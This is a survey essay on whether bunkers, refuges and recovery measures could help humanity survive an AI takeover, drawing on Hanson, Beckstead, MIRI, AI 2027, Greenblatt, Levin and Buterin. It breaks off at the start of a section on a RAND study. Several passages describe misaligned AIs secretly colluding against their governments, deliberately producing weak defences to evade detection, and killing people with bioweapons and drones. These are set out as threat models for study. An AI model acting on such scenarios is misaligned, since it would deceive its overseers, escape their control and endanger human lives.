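# Refuges and civilizational recovery measures against AI catastrophe

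## What refuges and recovery measures are meant to do

Refuges are places designed or chosen so that the people inside survive a global catastrophe and can help rebuild afterwards. Bunkers, remote islands and submarines are the usual candidates. This definition is close to one that Beckstead (2015) gives in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, which checks the idea against a long list of possible disasters. A recovery measure is a preparation that helps survivors rebuild, wherever they are, such as a seed store, a set of hand tools, a printed manual on making fertilizer, a way of producing food without much sunlight, or a government's emergency plan. A refuge that stores seeds and books serves both purposes, but a submarine with three months of food gives its crew shelter and almost nothing to rebuild with, and manuals kept in village libraries can help survivors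 rebuild without sheltering anyone.

The early proposals addressed wars, plagues, asteroid impacts and similar disasters. It is harder to say whether refuges and recovery measures would help against artificial intelligence, partly because "AI catastrophe" can mean several quite different events.

### The outcomes at stake

Extinction is the death of every human being, so a disaster that killed eight billion people but spared a few thousand islanders would not be extinction.

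Collapse is the loss of industry, states and large-scale trade across most of the world, with some people still alive. For example, a pandemic could kill so many people that power stations, ports and ministries shut down for lack of staff and the survivors turn to farming. Recovery is the return to an industrial society that governs itself, even if the survivors' descendants achieve it centuries later. If the descendants are still subsistence farmers, they have survived but not recovered.

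Evidence that civilization would collapse does not by itself show that humanity would go extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live all over the planet and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the people who survive the collapse of institutions.

The remaining terms concern AI itself. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human organization at almost every task. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. They might, for example, lock out their operators, take control of weapons and power grids, and leave no human institution able to reverse the takeover. Disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the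 future, whether or not people stay alive. It can happen without a takeover. Governments and companies might hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide better, until people have no practical way to take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a disempowered population could be large and prosperous.

### Where the proposal came from

The modern case for refuges starts with the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, a draft of a book chapter published the following year, Hanson (2007) began by observing that a rich society needs many specialized systems to work at once. A large shock breaks the coordination between them, so the damage can be vastly disproportionate to the shock.

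Hanson then asked how often very large shocks happen. For several kinds of disaster, the chance of an event that kills more than *s* people falls roughly as *s* to the power −α. For wars, he took α to be 0.41. When α is below one, most of the expected deaths come from the few largest events. This pattern must end somewhere, because deaths can't exceed the world's population. Hanson compared two possibilities for what happens near that limit.

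If people hardly differ in their ability to withstand a disaster, an event slightly worse than one that kills most people kills everyone. Using Hanson's figures for war, the chance of this is about one in a thousand each year, and a refuge has no role. But people may differ a great deal, because of distance, stored wealth, health or military strength. Hanson modeled this case with the formula 1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*, where *D* is the number of deaths, *S* is the severity of the disaster and *T* is the total population. When *S* is much larger than *T*, about *T*²/*S* people survive. The number of survivors shrinks slowly as disasters get worse, so killing the last few people takes a vastly stronger event. The yearly chance that everyone dies drops below one in three million, while the chance that fewer than a hundred people remain is about one in five hundred thousand.

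A refuge could matter in the gap between those last two figures, because a small group of survivors may be too few to carry on. The minimum viable population is the smallest group that can be expected to persist and reproduce over the long run. Hanson assumed it to be a hundred people living near one another, since groups of about seventy seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas. He also mentioned an estimate of ten thousand for a sexual species, so the number is very uncertain. In his model, halving the required number cuts the rate of fatal events by about a quarter. He imagined secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies and perhaps with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers as residents. He gave lower priority to libraries and machines, because a hundred people cannot run an industrial economy and he thought it mattered little, on a cosmic scale, whether the return to present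 living standards took one thousand years or a hundred thousand.

Hanson called the analysis very crude. The data behind his curves include no event that killed most of humanity, so the part of the model that supports refuges is guesswork.

Two later papers developed the argument. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, equated the value of preventing extinction with the value of all future human lives. In a passage quoted by Beckstead, he suggested that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space, and said he knew of no remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied one. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, added a reason from engineering. Engineers expect complicated systems to fail in unforeseen ways, so they add barriers that work whatever the cause, such as lifeboats. Jebari proposed permanently staffed underground refuges as a barrier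 of this kind against unforeseen extinction events. Cold War shelters would be unsuitable because they stand empty until the alarm, and someone carrying a slow-acting microbe could bring it inside.

### Why a poor bargain per life can still appeal

Such a refuge looks absurd by the usual standards of public spending. Jebari compared its price with that of an Ohio-class submarine, which costs $2 billion and carries a crew of 155, but acknowledged that the refuge might cost ten times as much. Even the lower price comes to about $13 million per place. If, for illustration, the refuge has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and does no other good, that price works out to about $13 trillion for each resident it can be expected to save.

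The calculation changes if it includes future people. If humanity lasts ten million years, about as long as a successful mammal species, trillions of people are still to come. If we count only one trillion of them, the same one-in-a-million chance yields a million expected future lives, at a cost of $2,000 each.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is the moral assumption that preventing the existence of future generations is a loss comparable to the deaths of people now alive. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes a different view, in which extinction is bad mainly because it kills everyone alive at the time, and so is not much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Someone who holds that view has little reason to pay for the refuge. The second assumption is factual and easier to overlook. It is an estimate of the chance that the refuge would secure those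 future lives. When a trillion lives are at stake, even a small chance of securing them makes almost any project look cheap, so the result depends on that estimate. Beckstead examined this chance.

### Beckstead's three conditions

Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described building a refuge as a bet on three things:

1. a global catastrophe happens;
2. the people in the refuge survive it;
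3. they have some advantage that lets them help civilization recover when people outside could not do so alone.

If any of these fails, so does the distinctive case for the refuge. For each disaster that earlier writers had proposed, Beckstead asked whether the residents would survive it and whether they would then be needed. He set aside how likely each disaster was.

| Class | Catastrophes in it | Prospects for a refuge |
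|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Alien invasion, runaway AI, self-replicating nanomachines, physics disasters, shutdown of a simulated universe | The residents die too |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Enough people and resources remain without it |
| Very long-term environmental damage | Climate change, gamma-ray bursts, supernovae | It leaves the problem in place |
| Intense destruction | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | The residents could conceivably be the only survivors |
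| Global food crisis | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter | A hidden food store might help |
| Social collapse | Exceptionally bad pandemics or wars | An organized group might help |

Beckstead calls catastrophes "overkill" if they are too destructive for a refuge to survive and "underkill" if they are too mild for a refuge to be needed. He counts earthquakes as underkill, whereas Hanson had treated them as a possible threat to most of humanity because their severity follows a power law. Beckstead replied that rock breaks before it can store enough energy for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and was nowhere near a global catastrophe.

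Beckstead found little between these extremes. An engineered pandemic is the most plausible way for refuge residents to become the only survivors, but the pathogen would also have to reach more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples, which would take a special effort, such as spraying from aircraft or spread through animals. He thought it more promising to make the weaker claim that residents might be the only survivors who know how an industrial society works. That knowledge could be hard to replace if, as the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues, industry arose in Europe through a lucky combination of cultural habits. Beckstead considered cobalt bombs, nuclear weapons that would spread long-lived radioactive cobalt, both unlikely and unlikely to kill everyone. There is no public evidence that anyone has built one, and the fallout would probably spread too unevenly.

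A food crisis could follow if dust or soot in the atmosphere cut harvests for years, or if the first disaster wrecked farming and transport. A refuge could not add much to the world's food, because grain stocks, livestock and fisheries are far larger than anything it could store. It might still help if there were enough food for some people but not for all. Equal sharing or constant fighting could then leave everyone with too little, and a secret, isolated store would avoid both. But an armed group could get the same result by seizing a grain elevator, without building anything in advance.

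Beckstead expected more than one person in ten thousand to survive a social collapse, which today would mean over 800,000 people. Most houses, farms and mines would still be there. A refuge would hold a tiny share of the remaining people, tools and skills, but it could offer a group that already has all of these in one place and knows how to work together, which he thought deserved further study. He judged it very doubtful that refuge residents would ever be the sole survivors, and somewhat doubtful that they would play a crucial part in recovery from a food crisis or a collapse. He guessed that money would do more good in biosecurity and nuclear security, in adding to the skills, capital and food that survivors would need, or in testing ways to scale up food production quickly. The last two are recovery measures, so his doubts about refuges do not extend to preparation in general.

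Later work has found about the same narrow gap between overkill and underkill. The review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that there is ample reason to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage, but that it is unclear how plausible it is that any of them would cause extinction. If these catastrophes would leave many survivors even without refuges, the main use of a refuge is to speed recovery or make it more likely.

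### Where AI fits

Beckstead gives runaway AI two sentences in his discussion of overkill. He groups it with alien invasion as a very powerful hostile force and concludes that "such forces would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors." He does not explain how the AI would find people in hiding or why it would try. Whether a superintelligence would find and kill survivors is a separate dispute.

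His verdict also covers only one way AI could cause a disaster. If a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a pathogen, a sealed refuge works no better or worse against the resulting pandemic than against any other engineered pandemic. If faulty AI advice helps to start a nuclear war, the survivors face a food crisis. Research on where people might best survive a catastrophe already covers several disasters that AI could cause or worsen, without treating AI as a separate danger. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) draws on 152 documents about nuclear war, impacts from space, volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, geomagnetic storms and pandemics. It finds no place on Earth that is resilient to all of these hazards, and it does not include AI takeover among them.

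Refuges and recovery measures are not designed for gradual disempowerment, in which no catastrophe occurs to prompt people to seal a refuge. Beckstead left out slow political and cultural changes, including the rise of a totalitarian regime, partly because he thought refuges would be of limited use against them.

### Survival and what comes after it

A survival-only measure raises the chance that humans survive but does nothing by itself to improve the future they then have. A refuge is the clearest example. If two hundred people survive an AI takeover by hiding in a mine, the AI will still hold the power it had when they went in. They will have escaped extinction but will be as disempowered as before. By contrast, research that succeeded in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend would both prevent the deaths and leave people in charge.

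Recovery measures can do somewhat more, since they may bring industry back sooner or make its return more likely. They are still survival measures in that a manual on smelting steel, for example, does not make the next industrial society any more careful with AI than the last one. Survival alone also does not undo the loss. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research group that studies the aftermath of catastrophes, argues that a catastrophe does permanent damage unless the survivors fully return to the path civilization was on, and that a catastrophe with permanent damage may matter as much as extinction.

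The case for building refuges and recovery measures against AI catastrophe depends on whether they would save anyone who would otherwise have died and, if so, what kind of future those people and their descendants would have.

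## Arguments about whether anyone could hide from a hostile superintelligence

Most disasters that people build refuges for eventually end. Dust settles out of the atmosphere, fallout decays, and an epidemic ends when the pathogen has nobody left to infect. The people in a refuge only have to outlast the danger, and its designers can estimate how long that will take and store enough food.

A hostile superintelligence might never go away, and it could respond to whatever the people in the refuge did. Beckstead placed it in his overkill class without giving reasons. Other writers have since given some, but a few have argued that a takeover would probably leave people alive.

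### How an adversary differs from an asteroid

Unlike an asteroid, a hostile superintelligence that failed to kill the people in one kind of shelter could work out what had protected them and try something else. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has spent two decades on the control of advanced AI, compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish keeps playing to win but changes its plan as soon as an opponent blocks it. MIRI also expects such an AI to prepare many approaches at once. Only one of them would have to work, so the designers of a refuge would have to anticipate them all.

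The builders of a refuge would have to choose its equipment before the doors closed. MIRI suggests picturing superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people. If a refuge had food for a year, those scientists could do ten thousand years of thinking before it ran out. MIRI acknowledges that technology would not advance ten thousand times as fast, because experiments and construction take time however fast the scientists think. Even so, their technology would move further ahead of the refuge's equipment for as long as the residents stayed inside.

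Secrecy could help protect a refuge from a hostile superintelligence, but refuges are hard to build in secret. Somebody has to buy the land, dig the hole and deliver the food, and a government refuge also needs a budget. An AI with access to company and official records could learn of most refuges before it had any reason to look for the people in them. If it controlled the surface, it might not need to break in, because it could wait for the supplies to run out.

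Even if a superintelligence could find everyone who hid, it might not try. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an AISafety.info article, discusses an argument from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters estimated the chances of several global disasters. Many participants thought it would be incredibly difficult to kill nearly everyone, because large populations already live in remote and harsh places and an AI would have little reason to pursue people who posed no threat to it. The tournament counted anything below 5,000 survivors as extinction, so these forecasters were claiming only that at least 5,000 people would survive.

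A participant in the forum discussion *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet?* reached a similar conclusion, arguing that an AI would weigh the effort of killing the last few people against the benefit and might leave some alive. The survivors would have stone-age technology at best. The participant also thought that bunkers probably wouldn't work, so on this view people would survive because they were not worth killing, wherever they lived.

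AISafety.info replies that people who hid from a superintelligence could still die from the side effects of its industry. A superintelligence in sole control of the world could expand its industry exponentially, and the only firm limits would be the matter and energy in the solar system. People in the Arctic or the Amazon might escape a deliberate attack but still die when waste heat or construction changed the whole planet and made their surroundings unlivable.

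Forecasters who have debated AI risk at length still disagree about it. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and skeptics. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved substantially toward the other. They were closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The worried group's median estimate was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%.

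### Bunkers and submarines in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, includes a brief but widely discussed account of people hiding from a superintelligence. In the darker of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AI systems are both misaligned. They secretly strike a bargain without their governments and hand over to a joint successor called Consensus-1. For a while, people enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income as robot factories spread. In mid-2030 the remaining people get in the way of the factories, and Consensus-1 kills most of them with biological weapons. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines."

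The scenario does not explain how the drones find a submarine or get into a bunker. Its outcome is believable mainly because of what happens earlier. By 2030, AI systems have been advising senior officials for more than two years and run the newest weapons, and their factories cover large parts of the land and sea. Any government that built a refuge during those years would have done so with AI advisers present.

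If the drones had missed a bunker, its residents would have gained a few years at most. By 2035 in the story, machines have covered the Earth's surface with data centers, laboratories and particle colliders, and the only traces of humanity are stored genomes and brain scans.

A story like this can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. *AI 2027* doesn't treat even its dates as firm, and a note gives median estimates ranging from 2028 to 2035. The scenario is more useful for showing how much has to go wrong before anyone needs the bunker. By the time the drones arrive, people have already lost control of their armies, factories and governments.

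### The case that everyone dies

The best-known argument that superintelligence would cause human extinction is in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare, a law and national security publication, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Yudkowsky and Soares expect present methods to produce AI systems with strange goals that nobody chose. They compare a war between people and a superintelligence to one between a cavalry regiment of 1825 and a modern army.

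A MIRI document argues that such a system would end human life. People need air, sunlight, water and food, and an AI could use the same matter and energy for something else. People might also build a second superintelligence with different goals, so an AI that could easily and permanently remove that threat probably would. Even an AI too powerful to be threatened by rivals could kill everyone by accident. If its machines copied themselves fast enough, their heat and waste could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

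Of these reasons, only the threat of a rival gives an AI a motive to hunt for people in hiding. The others apply even to a refuge that is never found, so better camouflage would not address them. For example, a perfectly concealed bunker still has to shed heat, and it can't do that for long on an overheating planet.

Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence might trade with people instead. According to the law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker partner. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party gains more by taking over than by trading. Its example is horses, many of which people turned into glue after the car arrived rather than continuing to trade with them. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that healthy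 and free people are almost never the most efficient means to whatever an AI is trying to achieve, so people would stay alive and well only if the AI cared about them to some degree.

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* explains that the book's title is not a claim of certainty. It compares the title to a warning shouted at a friend about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody should count on it. The piece calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

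Kraus doubts that a misaligned AI would be certain to win. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would put more obstacles in the AI's way. By the time a full superintelligence appeared, there might also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might oppose it. If he is right, a takeover is less likely to succeed, but this would not help people hiding after a successful one.

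### Greenblatt's three routes to death

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if an AI takeover succeeded. He guesses that about 50% of the people alive at the time would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, so the figures are more useful for understanding his reasoning than for measuring the risk.

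He defines extinction and death broadly. Extinction means that every human being is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Death includes drastic changes to someone's mind without their consent, and scanning a person's brain into a computer if they would object on reflection. A refuge whose residents survived for fifty years and then died would not have prevented extinction by this definition.

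He describes three ways in which people might die.

- **The takeover itself.** An AI might kill large numbers of people because this makes it easier to seize power or hold on to it. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many.
- **Industrial expansion.** An AI that already holds power might boil the oceans, use up the biosphere for energy and materials, or take the planet apart.
- **Active motives.** An AI might want people dead, or want to alter them so much that they would in effect be dead. Training puts a great deal of information about humans in front of an AI, so it might acquire peculiar preferences about them.

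Greenblatt thinks the AI's expansion would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to prevent those deaths. The disagreement is about how strong that motive would have to be.

### Why a very small motive might be enough

Greenblatt argues that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. An AI that planned to spread through the universe could house humanity somewhere safe while its industry grew. He expects this to delay the expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, and it might accept that loss if it cared even that much about human survival.

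Greenblatt also considers whether an AI that doesn't care about humans for their own sake might keep them alive as part of a trade. It might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. More speculatively, it might engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%.

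A small motive to spare humans might still not save anyone. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. Several AI systems might be racing one another and unable to agree on a pause. Or an AI might never act on something that mattered so little to it, just as human organizations neglect easy, minor goals unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt gives these possibilities a combined chance of about 20%. Multiplying the 85% chance that the motive is present by the remaining 80% gives 68%, so the motive would be present and sufficient in roughly 70% of takeovers.

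He then adjusts for the chance, perhaps 30%, that the AI has a much stronger motive to keep people alive, and for the chance that it does not want to expand quickly. He estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Even an AI motivated enough to keep people alive may preserve very little else. Greenblatt notes that it might still boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. The AI would have built that shelter and could supply it for as long as it chose, so a bunker that people had prepared for themselves would add little.

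In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that partly human-like values would produce a partly good future. They argue that an AI's preferences would interact, so everything else it wanted would distort a slight wish to preserve humans. People who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that was fond of humans might want to alter them too. It might hold people to the moral outlook of the 2020s forever, or grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. They think that caring about people in a way that leaves them alive and free is a narrow target that developers are unlikely to hit by accident.

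This is a stronger objection to the hope of a good life under AI rule than to Greenblatt's estimate of extinction. Several of the futures that Yudkowsky and Soares describe contain living people. But Greenblatt counts drastically altering people as killing them, so some of their examples would raise his death toll too.

A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes agreed with his general reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10–15%. The reader gave only 1% to preferences left over from training, because developers who could instill them properly would probably have prevented the takeover. Most of the rest came from possible dealings with aliens. With the reader's figure in place of Greenblatt's 85%, a small motive to spare humans would be present and sufficient in only about 10% of takeovers. Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction therefore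 depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

Greenblatt's argument also requires the AI to set aside a small share of its resources for humans, however large the total turns out to be. If billions of galaxies are within reach, even a billionth of them is several galaxies. An AI might mildly prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, but still let everyone die to gain one more galaxy. Many people have values that hold regardless of the amount at stake, and would refuse to wipe out a village for any sum of money. Whether AI systems would acquire such values through training is an open question.

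### What the figures imply for a shelter

Greenblatt's extinction estimates below are all conditional on a takeover. He doesn't discuss refuges, so the last column is an inference from his descriptions.

| Cause of extinction | Greenblatt's estimate | What people in a refuge would face |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A planet that stays uninhabitable |
| Active motives | 4% | An all-powerful AI with a particular interest in humans |
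| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | Attacks that may be aimed mainly at people who could resist |

The 5% applies only to the 85% of cases in which industrial expansion does not kill everyone, so it adds about 4 percentage points. The total is about 23%, close to Greenblatt's 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 points and brings expected deaths to about half the population.

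Refuges could plausibly prevent extinction mainly in the last row. A bunker cannot outlast the permanent loss of a habitable planet, and it offers poor protection against an AI that has unlimited time and is specifically targeting its occupants. But during the takeover itself, the AI may need only to break organized resistance. It could stop once nobody left could threaten it, and it might not consider a few hundred people in a mine a threat.

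Greenblatt also expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. A weaker system is also more likely to overlook people in hiding. To some extent, then, refuges have the best chance in the takeovers where an AI has the most reason to kill large numbers of people.

The possible benefit is still small. If refuges saved a viable group in all of these cases and the AI then left the group alone, the chance of extinction given a takeover would fall from about 23% to about 19%. If they worked in one case out of ten, it would fall by less than half a percentage point. Refuges would also fail to prevent some of the deaths in the last row, because an AI that feared a rival superintelligence might insist on finding everyone. Before comparing refuges with other projects, we would have to multiply any remaining benefit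 by the chance that a takeover happens.

### Levin's case for all or nothing

Greenblatt's estimates imply a substantial chance that an AI kills billions of people but not everyone. Levin thinks this is unlikely and expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or everyone.

One of Levin's reasons is that people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, people would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also argues that societies resist damage well up to a point and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths down during an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can shield civilians from massacre until it loses. Once both had failed, he thinks, little would protect the rest of the population from a hostile superintelligence.

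He compares the range of outcomes to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill a middling share of the passengers, because few combinations of speed and angle produce that result. He also doubts that a rogue AI would be as rational as Greenblatt's argument requires. He says that when current systems defy people, they have often slipped into a confused or malicious persona, and a superintelligence in that condition might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed itself.

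Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence leaves humanity extinct or reduced to a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's because they cover every outcome of superintelligence, including those without a takeover. Their estimates for a takeover are comparable, with Levin expecting about 89% of people to die and Greenblatt expecting 50%.

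The airliner comparison is the weakest part of his case. Passengers in one cabin suffer much the same forces, whereas people scattered over a planet differ greatly in how exposed they are. This kind of variation left survivors in Hanson's model. Greenblatt also mentions that an AI might show restraint because it wanted human allies while it was still consolidating its power. Levin's point about resistance is harder to dismiss. If an AI turns to extermination because people have become a threat, it has a motive to look for those in hiding and is less likely to stop early.

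A distribution like Levin's weakens the case for refuges and recovery measures. Recovery measures are most useful when a disaster kills a large part of humanity and leaves the rest free to rebuild. Levin gives the whole middle range of outcomes only 8%, and some survivors in that range might live under the AI's control.

### Buterin's case for defense

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the assumption in the arguments so far that an AI could kill most people whenever it chose to. *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik, 2025) accepts the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument but objects to its ending. He says the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay about where they were, even though medicine has advanced enough by 2029 to cure cancer and aging.

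Buterin proposes several layers of protection against disease. Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light would clean the air. Automatic tests would detect infections within hours, and sensors would pick up unfamiliar viruses in the environment. Treatments would strengthen the immune system. He roughly estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, within his overall range of 10 to 20.

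An epidemic grows only if each patient infects more than one other person on average. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, dividing by 18 brings the number down to about 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. Buterin says this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. The calculation assumes that the layers work independently and that nearly everyone has them. It is also less informative about a pathogen that an adversary designed with these defenses in mind.

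He does not promise that people would win such a war, and he concedes that defenses against disease would not stop drones. His argument is partly about deterrence. An AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose from an attack that only partly succeeds, so it may decide not to attack if partial failure is likely. Refuges would probably add little to this deterrence, because a few hundred people underground could not retaliate. The survival of cities, armies and rival AI systems might do more to deter an AI.

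Buterin states three preconditions for protecting more than a small community of enthusiasts. Local authorities, or AI systems loyal to them, must run physical security, so that the leading AI does not control it everywhere. The leading AI must be unable to hack every region's defenses at once. It must also not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defenses.

He considers the first of these a political choice that could go either way, and he is more hopeful about the others than many experts are. He argues that if defenders also have AI tools that find bugs, they can remove the flaws in critical software before releasing it. AI systems that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them could help them resist persuasion. Such an assistant would only need to be nearly as capable as the persuader to warn its owner.

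### Who would build the defenses?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay with his own objections, and other researchers joined the discussion. He conceded a good deal. He suspected that real events would be more like a chaotic war than the single clean strike in his scenario, and said that he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story short.

But he argued that while Buterin's preconditions might be enough to prevent an instant and total victory for the AI, they would not be enough to win the war that followed. Even if France protected its power grid and networks perfectly, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies combined.

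Kokotajlo's main objection was that nobody would have a trustworthy AI to build the defenses with. In his scenario, the first superintelligences are all misaligned and use their lead to absorb or ruin competitors. The medical devices and loyal assistants that Buterin describes would therefore come from the systems they were supposed to guard against. Abram Demski made the same point in the discussion, arguing that if a defense stood in the way of a takeover, the AI systems could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. He added that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any that people had thought of.

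Tom Davidson replied that holding back on defense would be risky for an AI. The company's employees, who would also want to survive, could ask the AI for its fifty best defense ideas and ask human experts for fifty of their own. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be evidence of misalignment, and the company could retrain the AI. Davidson admitted that a company might not go to this much trouble. Kokotajlo thought the test would fail anyway, because the AI could run plenty of impressive defense projects and leave out only the ones that mattered, and people would never agree that the omissions were sinister.

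The two also disagreed about how far a trustworthy AI could fall behind the leader. Kokotajlo feared that it would lose if it was six months behind. Davidson thought a six-month gap "seems fine," because factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He doubted that any would, since the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than three months.

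The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later explored a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, written at the start of 2026. In that scenario, two strong competitors trail the leader by only one month. Such a close race weakens Kokotajlo's assumption about concentrated power but does not make any of the competing systems trustworthy. Lukas Finnveden warned in the earlier discussion that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson answered that any one of them could instead side with people and expose the others, and that people could use legal institutions to make credible offers. Finnveden agreed that such offers were worth trying but doubted that people would offer enough.

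Yudkowsky questioned whether people would build defenses in time. He observed that chatbots had already drawn some users into psychotic beliefs, and nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of those beliefs. The technical possibility of a defense matters less if people wait for the harm before building it.

Buterin makes a strong case that extinction does not follow just because the most capable AI is hostile, since other capable systems might stop it. But he has not shown who would build those systems or why people could trust them, and Kokotajlo challenged him to write a scenario that did. Refuges raise a similar problem of trust, because modern filters, sensors and life-support controls may increasingly depend on AI for their design and software. A refuge equipped earlier with simple machinery would avoid this dependence but would face a much more advanced opponent.

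### Surviving without recovering

People who hid through a lasting takeover would still be disempowered when they came out, and the AI could stop any attempt to rebuild.

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* explains that the forecasters who expected remote populations to survive thought the AI might ignore such people at least until they started to rebuild civilization. Since their safety would depend on their weakness, a refuge that gave them the tools and knowledge to restore industry could remove the AI's reason for leaving them alone.

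*How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, a forum essay in favor of preparing for the worst, reaches a similar conclusion. Its advice depends on the kind of hostility. If the AI only wants raw materials, the essay advises people to get as far away as they can or live where there is little worth mining. If it kills only those it considers dangerous, they should be harmless and, above all, not try to build another AI. If it regards all humans as a threat at first, it may lose interest once it is secure, and the survivors should adapt to its rule. The essay compares such an AI to a god who would not bother to kill ants. One reader replied that people kill many ants, so being harmless isn't enough, and people would have to be useful or take more resources to kill than they used up.

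In the exchange about Buterin's essay, a commenter called Viliam considered a better-prepared group of survivors who had advanced protective equipment, grew their own food, recycled their air and water, and had a small AI that obeyed them. Viliam argued that they would need an economy stronger than the hostile AI's to regain control, and that they could not build one without being noticed. They might last for decades underground as long as they did nothing important.

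Seeds, hand tools and medical manuals could still help people in this position live longer and with less pain in small farming communities, which an indifferent AI might tolerate. Recovery would depend on restoring steelworks, power grids and computer factories, but plans for doing so would be much harder to use.

Greenblatt's estimates are more hopeful, but he also accepts that people would remain disempowered after a takeover that did not cause extinction, and he expects the future to be much less good. Yudkowsky and Soares, discussing AIs that care a little about humans, say it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale for humanity to end up in a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars with life.

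Humanity could recover if the AI's control ended while the Earth was still habitable. The AI might break down, for instance, or destroy itself in a war with a rival. A refuge that kept people alive until then could matter enormously, but its designers could not estimate how long it would have to last. Their task is more manageable if a takeover fails early, or if people use AI to cause a disaster but no AI takes power, because the survivors could then rebuild without an AI in control.

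## Scenario studies of AI disasters that leave survivors

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report, RAND Corporation researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked whether an AI could use any threat that people already understand to kill every human being. Most arguments about a hostile superintelligence don't specify how it would kill people, since it might invent methods that nobody has thought of.

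### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tested it by looking for such a scenario in nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not count collapse as extinction, and they asked only whether an AI could wipe out humanity, not whether it would try.

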